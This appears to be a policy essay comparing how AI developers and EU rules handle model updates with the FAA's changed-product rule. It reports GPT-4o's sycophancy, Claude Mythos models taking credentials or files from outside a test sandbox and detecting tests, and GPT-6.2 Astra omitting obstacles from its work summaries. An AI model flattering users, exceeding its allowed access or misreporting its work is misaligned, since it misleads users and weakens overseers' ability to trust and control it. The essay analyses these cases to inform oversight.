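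Anthropic's Risk Reports make some inherited claims explicit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models might have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately tried to train models badly, a review of how it trained the current ones, and an assessment of their alignment. The argument from earlier models takes up about one page and the alignment assessment about six. That seems the right balance, because experience with earlier models would be a poor guide if capabilities and tendencies changed suddenly with scale, and the report lists this possibility among its limitations.

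OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), the company's reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards are the industry's main tool for being open about safety tests. In May, OpenAI published some safety results for the model on a new web page.

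Whether GPT-4.1 was a large step depended on the baseline. It was better at coding than GPT-4o, which many customers would have been replacing, but less capable than OpenAI's reasoning models. For severe risks, the comparison with the reasoning models supports OpenAI's reason, because a weaker model is unlikely to create a danger that a stronger one does not. But the stronger models' results don't show customers how often GPT-4.1 refuses dangerous requests.

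### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a GPT-4o update without announcing it in advance and withdrew it later the same month. The company expected the update to be "fairly subtle", and no one described it as a large step in capability.

The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new reward probably strengthened the model's tendency to flatter. It also found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

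The finished version did well in the automated tests and the user trial, and had also been through OpenAI's safety checks. Those checks focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them mostly to track its general progress rather than to block a launch.

The trial with users was a particularly weak check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably score well.

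Only the hands-on testers raised any concern. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Managers gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called that decision the biggest mistake of the launch.

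The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

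OpenAI then changed its process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only a proxy measure or testers' impressions and the user trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy are part of the launch process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some versions go first to users who volunteer to try them and comment.
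- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

These changes are sensible. The first is the most important because it gives the company a reason to act on a warning it can't measure. However, they are all promises about a process that outsiders can't observe. OpenAI had updated its Preparedness Framework ten days before the release, but the framework's capability triggers would not have helped. The framework concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it doesn't cover an update that makes a chatbot flatter its users, however many people use the chatbot.

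### How little a version number says

GPT-4o kept the same name through all its updates, including the one OpenAI withdrew. A new version number isn't much more informative, as two releases from November 2026 show.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox (a closed environment for running software) that it had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. On this measure, Mythos 5.2 was much closer to Opus 5.5 than to the earlier Mythos model.

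If the test reflects real use, a company that had kept Mythos 5 away from sensitive systems would have been wrong to assume that Mythos 5.2 was just as risky. However, some of the improvement could come from the model recognising the test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

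OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra changed less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. It did worse on two tests because it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A user who leaves the model to work alone and reads only its final summary might not learn of the obstacle.

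OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Because the instructions are part of Codex rather than the model, a firm that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 Astra can't assume that it will see the same reduction. If the firm reuses a safety case written for GPT-6 Astra, it should first check whether its agent reports failures honestly.

An average over all the alignment tests would have hidden both results. A list of the tests on which the new version did worse would be more informative to a customer than its version number or overall score.

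### The case for lighter checks

Developers have good reasons not to repeat every test. A full assessment can include weeks of work by experts. OpenAI lists laboratory studies in biology and evaluations by outside organisations as examples of its deeper investigations, and few companies could arrange these for every small update.

OpenAI also argues that progress in reasoning lets it improve models more often and with less training than before. It therefore runs automated tests, with pass marks fixed in advance, on every model its framework covers. From time to time, it carries out deeper investigations to check that the automated tests still measure the right thing. This is better than using automated tests alone, but a fault those tests can't detect may remain in several versions before the next deeper investigation.

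Assessing models more often can also make the assessments worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval. Measuring what a model can do takes skill and time because testers have to find the prompts and tools that bring out its full abilities. A rushed test tends to make a model look less dangerous than it is. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one.

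The strongest reason not to require a full assessment for every change is that some updates are safety fixes, which the assessment would delay. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the model remains exposed until it is fixed. Under its October 2024 plans, Anthropic would quickly retrain the filters that screen its models' inputs and outputs, and test them against the new attack. In the meantime, staff could change the model's instructions if necessary.

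The GPT-4o case supports this argument only in part. OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday night helped users immediately, and a long assessment would have delayed it. But the full fix was to restore a version OpenAI had already tested and used, which required no new safety claim. A developer that keeps its last good version ready can remove a new fault quickly and still take its time over the replacement. Restoring an earlier version doesn't fix a fault that every version shares, as with many jailbreaks.

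A developer could release an urgent fix after short tests and complete the rest of the assessment within a fixed period. That would address the objection about delay while still requiring a full assessment of every update called a fix.

### Developers classify their own changes

Lighter checks are safe only if someone correctly identifies the updates that need fuller testing. In aviation, the authority makes the final decision on how to classify a change, whereas under the AI companies' frameworks, the company that wants to release the model decides.

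At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group determines whether the framework covers an unclear case, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google's framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name who decides.

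*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that framework, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, about the 2024 version, objected that the CEO who reviews the evidence has a huge incentive to release the model, since holding it back might put the company at risk.

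That incentive probably matters most for moderate updates, because a company can plausibly call a moderate gain immaterial but can hardly deny that its new flagship is a new model. The frameworks also contain no general commitment to publish decisions that a version needs no full assessment, so outsiders may never be able to dispute them. The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further by requiring a provider that relies on its "similarly safe or safer" comparison to justify this to the AI Office.

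Companies can also use this freedom to be more cautious than their rules require. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even where its commitments do not cover the case. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. An outside authority with a fixed list of triggers might not have required this pause.

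Anthropic has also set up more checks on its own judgement than the other two frameworks describe. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. This review does not cover the substance of the company's decisions, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had judged a model not to be significantly more capable without checking whether that judgement was correct.

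A review of a Risk Report's substance is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. It is required when the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

The first of these conditions became harder to interpret in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, because one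 is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But the rule on outside review refers to a model that has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic could meet the threshold as a company and still not have to let outsiders review its next Risk Report.

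## How accumulated changes and old exemptions are limited

Regulators who assess each change separately can miss how much a product has changed through small steps. When rules exempt products already on the market, some of those products can stay exempt for years after newer ones have to comply. Aviation authorities limit both accumulated changes and old exemptions, and AI rules contain some similar limits.

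### How the FAA adds up small changes

The FAA rewrote the changed product rule in 2000 partly because small approved changes had added up to significant differences from the original products, according to its later notice about the rule, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

A manufacturer therefore has to count earlier changes of the same kind when it proposes a new one. In the FAA's example, a manufacturer wants to make an aircraft 5% heavier after earlier increases of 4% and 3%. The FAA treats this as an increase of about 12%. For an airliner, the total passes the 10% mark at which a weight increase is significant by itself, although none of the three increases does.

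The count goes back only to the last time the manufacturer adopted newer versions of the relevant standards. If it had adopted the latest structural standards when it made the earlier increases, only the new 5% would count. An unrelated change in between doesn't reset the count. In the FAA committee's example, an aircraft becomes 9% heavier, gets new cockpit displays, then becomes another 10% heavier. The manufacturer didn't adopt newer standards for loads and structure when it added the displays, so it has to account for the combined 19%.

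A manufacturer that plans several steps towards one goal must tell the FAA about the plan when it applies for the first step, and the FAA classifies the whole sequence. Other companies can also modify an aircraft under a supplemental type certificate. If two such modifications work only together, the committee says they must count as one change.

Manufacturers have to review old exceptions in a similar way. Suppose a manufacturer derived the X-200 airliner from the X-100, and then the X-300 from the X-200. The FAA let the X-200 keep the X-100's edition of the damage tolerance standard, which covers how well a structure withstands cracks and other damage, and the X-300 kept it too. When the manufacturer proposes to change the X-300, it has to examine the combined effect of the earlier redesigns and decide whether the aircraft now needs to meet a newer edition.

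Some exceptions depend on a particular design feature that partly makes up for the gap between the old standard and the new one. The FAA committee proposes writing this practice into the rule. Any later change or repair that reduced the feature's protection would then invalidate the exception.

The choice of standards at the start of a project can also expire. An application to change an airliner is valid for five years, and an application for most other products for three. If a significant change takes longer, the manufacturer must adopt a later application date and either meet the newer standards or justify exceptions.

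### A fixed design for comparison

Deciding when accumulated changes amount to a new aircraft is harder. Under the FAA's circular, a series of changes can require a new type certificate. But manufacturers have usually compared each new version only with the one they were modifying. Under that method, a series of moderate changes never requires a new certificate, even if the latest version has little in common with the original.

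The FAA committee's own examples show how much an aircraft can change through accumulated modifications. The weight and thrust of the Cessna 560XL business jet grew by up to 87% from the initial type certificate. The Piper Cub, a light aircraft, gained more than 400% in thrust between its J-3 version and the last PA-18, with one new certificate issued in between. The committee maintains that the Cessna's growth never required a nearly complete reassessment. That may be true, but the usual comparison gave manufacturers little reason to check whether one was needed.

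The International Authorities Working Group's (IAWG) *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) proposed a "reference type design" to solve this problem. This is a fixed configuration for which the manufacturer has shown that the whole aircraft complies. The manufacturer would compare a later version with that design to determine whether it needs a new type certificate, but would still use the baseline, the version it is modifying, to determine whether a change is significant.

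#### Why manufacturers resisted

Many existing aircraft were already near or past the proposed limits for a new certificate. Under the authorities' plan, even a modest improvement to one of them could require a new certificate, which would subject the aircraft to the current rules on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. The FAA committee warned in 2024 that manufacturers might then abandon some improvements, including ones that would make aircraft safer.

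The committee also thought the authorities had assumed that each aircraft family develops in a single line, whereas manufacturers often develop several branches from different models. It objected to the condition that a manufacturer could establish a newer reference design only if the whole aircraft met the latest standards without exceptions. The committee argued that this would discourage manufacturers from reassessing a whole aircraft before they had to.

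It asked for a five-year transition and for permanent relief for aircraft already near or over the limits. Under that relief, manufacturers could increase characteristics such as weight, thrust and wing area by up to another 10% without a new certificate. It also proposed exceptions for safety fixes, for special uses such as firefighting, and for any other change the FAA found acceptable. The concern about stranded investment is reasonable, but this relief would weaken the limit most for the aircraft already furthest from their original designs.

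#### The compromise of July 2026

In its 2026 report, the FAA committee accepted the authorities' main demand, which was that a new reference design meet a single edition of the standards across the entire aircraft. The committee's 2024 version would have allowed some older standards if the design met the safety aims of the newer ones.

In return, manufacturers would get more flexibility. They would be held to the edition of the rules in force when they originally applied, even if the project overran. One type certificate could have several reference designs, and a manufacturer could add another later by doing the missing work on an existing model.

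In one of the committee's examples, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 to fit a heavier engine with a larger fan, and expects approval by December 2027. The project runs two years late, which moves the effective application date to February 2025. The changed and affected areas then have to meet the February 2025 standards, unless the manufacturer justifies an exception. However, the whole aircraft needs to meet only the February 2023 standards to become a reference design.

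In another example, an approved aircraft's fire extinguishers and cargo compartments meet older standards than the rest of the aircraft. The manufacturer makes two further changes to bring them up to the same edition of the standards as the rest, and the FAA then accepts the result as a reference design. If the old test evidence no longer exists, the manufacturer has to recreate it.

Each new reference design restarts the count of accumulated changes, so an aircraft could in theory keep growing under the same certificate for decades. But the manufacturer can restart the count only by showing that the entire aircraft meets one fairly recent edition of the standards, which achieves most of what a new certificate would. That seems a good trade-off, provided the FAA doesn't accept very old application dates.

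The committee still does not generally favour the idea and offered the compromise in case the FAA goes ahead with it. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), Congress has given the FAA three years to publish a final rule, which suggests a decision in 2027.

### Three modifiers in a row

The European Commission's one-third criterion for modified general-purpose models applies to each modification separately. Suppose Company A trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the weights. Company B trains the model further and publishes its version, Company C does the same to B's version, and Company D to C's. B, C and D each use 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 30% of what A used.

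| Company | Its compute as a share of A's | Its compute as a share of the total in the model it received | All modifications so far as a share of A's compute | Total compute in its version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| C | 30% | 23% | 60% | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| D | 30% | 19% | 90% | 1.14 × 10²⁵ |

The European Commission's guidelines compare the compute "used for the modification" with the training compute of "the original model". They do not specify which model is the original in a chain like this and have no rule for adding up successive modifications. If the original is A's model, each company's share is 30%. If it is the model each company received, the shares for C and D are even lower. Either way, no company exceeds one-third, although together the three have used almost as much compute as A.

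Earlier training does count when a company works out whether its model carries systemic risk. Under the guidelines' annex, a company that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them. D's version therefore exceeds the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But D is not a provider under the one-third criterion, which is only indicative, and A may never have heard of D.

If the Commission added up modifications as the FAA does, C's total would be 60%, which crosses the threshold. This would stop the chain from growing unnoticed, but C would become a provider partly because of B's work. Aviation authorities can expect a modifier to account for earlier changes because they approve and record those changes. C may not know how much compute B used or what data B trained on, and B has no duty under the Act to document its modification. Even if A keeps its own documentation up to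 date, that documentation covers only 53% of the compute that went into D's version.

Voluntary records are unlikely to fill this gap. In Chae and colleagues' study, Hugging Face developers rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had shaped theirs. Someone at the end of a chain of modified models may be unable even to identify all the earlier versions.

Adding up compute across successive modifications would also rarely bring ordinary fine-tuning to the one-third threshold. A thousand modifications the size of the clinic assistant's medical training would total about 2% of it. Any one of them, or their combined effect, could still weaken the model's refusals.

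### Comparing each update with a fixed version

To limit changes in behaviour, comparing each update with a fixed reference version is more useful than keeping a running total of compute. Suppose the clinic assistant refuses 97% of dangerous requests, and its developer accepts any update that lowers that rate by no more than two percentage points from the previous version. Four updates each lower it by 1.5 points. All four pass, but the assistant now refuses only 91% of dangerous requests and answers 9%, three times the original 3%. If the developer had compared every update with the original version, the second would have failed because it was three points worse.

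Google comes close to this approach because it usually compares a model with the last fully assessed checkpoint, so small gains in capability add up until the next full assessment.

The EU's Code of Practice also requires a comparison with a single earlier model, but the provider can change which model it uses. The Code's main conditions for a safe reference model do not seem to prevent a version that passes as "similarly safe or safer" from becoming the next reference. The small gains in dangerous capability that a provider may disregard could therefore add up to a material increase over several versions without any single comparison showing it. The AI Office could guard against this by asking providers to also compare each new version with the oldest suitable reference.

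Comparing each update with the same old version requires the developer to keep that version working and repeat the same tests, which become less useful as newer models learn to recognise them. A company that uses a model through an online service may lose access to the old version when the supplier retires it. The company can still apply a fixed pass mark, such as refusing at least 95% of dangerous requests, to every update. This catches gradual decline without the old model, as long as nobody lowers the mark.

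### Reviews on a fixed schedule

Regular reviews can also catch changes that were too small to trigger an assessment. Providers that sign the Code of Practice have to give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. There are three exemptions:

- The model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools and access it has been given have not changed since the last report.
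- The provider will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

The first exemption is narrow, because even a small update would normally change something. The third matters more for accumulated changes, since it relies on the same comparison that can miss them. The schedule also doesn't cover a cheaper model that is no longer among the provider's most capable, even if far more people use it.

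The provider must also update the report outside the schedule whenever something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must finish the update before releasing the change. The schedule therefore mainly guards against changes that the provider has judged immaterial one by one.

Laws set fixed intervals less often. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing that risk but does not specify how often. When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, Article 44 limits the certificate to four years for the uses in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products. The outside body can extend it only after a reassessment. Providers of recruitment software usually assess their own systems, so this limit does not apply to them. California's SB 53 requires large developers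 to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, but a developer can revise its framework without retesting any model.

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports go further than the Code's schedule in covering all the company's publicly released models, but Anthropic set the timetable itself and can change it.

### High-risk systems already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk AI systems that were on the market before the cut-off date from the high-risk requirements, unless they undergo "significant changes" in their design from that date onwards.

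The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed these requirements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, on the information site euaiact.com, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for products. The exemption's cutoff dates moved with the requirements, so companies have longer to market systems that may never need an assessment under the Act.

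The Omnibus also clarified that if a provider has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model can share the exemption while the design stays the same. A vendor that sells its recruitment software to one shop chain in November 2027 could therefore sell identical copies to other customers in 2030 under the exemption. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

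The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A change that the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment is not a substantial modification. Older, exempt systems have never had that assessment, so on a literal reading, the exemption could end the first time the recruitment vendor retrains its model in a way that affects accuracy for different groups of applicants.

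Counting even small changes would prevent a long series of updates from escaping review, but it would also give the vendor a reason not to correct a biased model. If authorities overlook small changes instead, they will have to decide whether to add those changes up. Article 111 has no counterpart to the FAA's rule on accumulated weight increases. The natural comparison is with the system as it was on the cut-off date, because the exemption depends on changes from that date. The vendor would then have to keep that version and its test results, which few vendors may think to do for an exempt system.

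### The model from June 2025

For general-purpose models, Article 111 sets a deadline instead of an open-ended exemption. Providers' duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus did not change these dates.

Suppose a company released a model in June 2025 and a retrained version of it in September 2026. The European Commission's guidelines apply the later deadline of August 2027 to such a model throughout its lifecycle, including the provider's own later work on it. The retrained version would therefore have a grace period of almost eleven months after its release, even if it were far more capable than the original.

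Small differences in the facts would change the result:

| What happens in September 2026 | When the duties apply to the new version |
|---|---|
| The maker retrains the June 2025 model | From 2 August 2027 |
| The maker releases a model from a new large pre-training run | At once |
| Another company retrains the June 2025 model with more than a third of its original compute | Presumably at once, for that company |
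| Another company retrains it with less | No new provider; the maker's deadline stays the same |

The release date matters more than the training date. If the company had finished training its model in June 2025 but released it that September, it would have had no grace period. The Commission expected such companies to contact the AI Office early if they foresaw difficulties.

The Commission's reading has a practical basis, since different deadlines for the old and new parts of the same model would be hard to apply, and the grace period lasts only two years. Under the guidelines, a provider that cannot undo past training or recover information about old data does not have to retrain the model, but it must disclose and justify the gap.

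This reasoning doesn't easily apply to September 2026. By then the company had known its duties for more than a year and could have recorded the sources of its new data as it collected them. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could decide that the grace period covers only the model as it stood in August 2025. Until a court does, a company can benefit from building on an old pre-training run instead of starting a new one.

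### What an old aircraft keeps

A manufacturer that lengthened an old airliner in September 2026 would get no automatic grace period for the new fuselage section and the areas it affected, but the unaffected areas could keep their old standards for as long as the manufacturer built the aircraft.

| Product | What it keeps | Until when | What the maker has to do after a large change |
|---|---|---|---|
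| Aircraft | Older editions of the standards | No fixed date | Meet the latest standards for the change and affected areas, unless an exception applies |
| High-risk AI system from before the cut-off | Exemption from the high-risk requirements | No fixed date, except for public authorities | Meet the requirements for the whole system |
| General-purpose model from before August 2025 | Exemption from the provider's duties | 2 August 2027 | Nothing extra before the deadline, if the change builds on the same pre-training run |

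An aircraft allowed to stay under an old standard has at least met that standard, and the authority has a record of how. An exempt AI system may never have had to meet a comparable requirement, so the argument for leaving a proven design alone is weaker for AI unless the provider can show its own test results or a good record in use.

The FAA can also apply some later safety requirements to existing airliners even when nobody is changing their design, and manufacturers cannot use the changed product rule's exceptions to avoid them. Older general-purpose models will similarly have to meet newer requirements by the August 2027 deadline. Article 111 sets no such deadline for a private employer's recruitment software, which can stay outside the high-risk requirements as long as its design does not change significantly.
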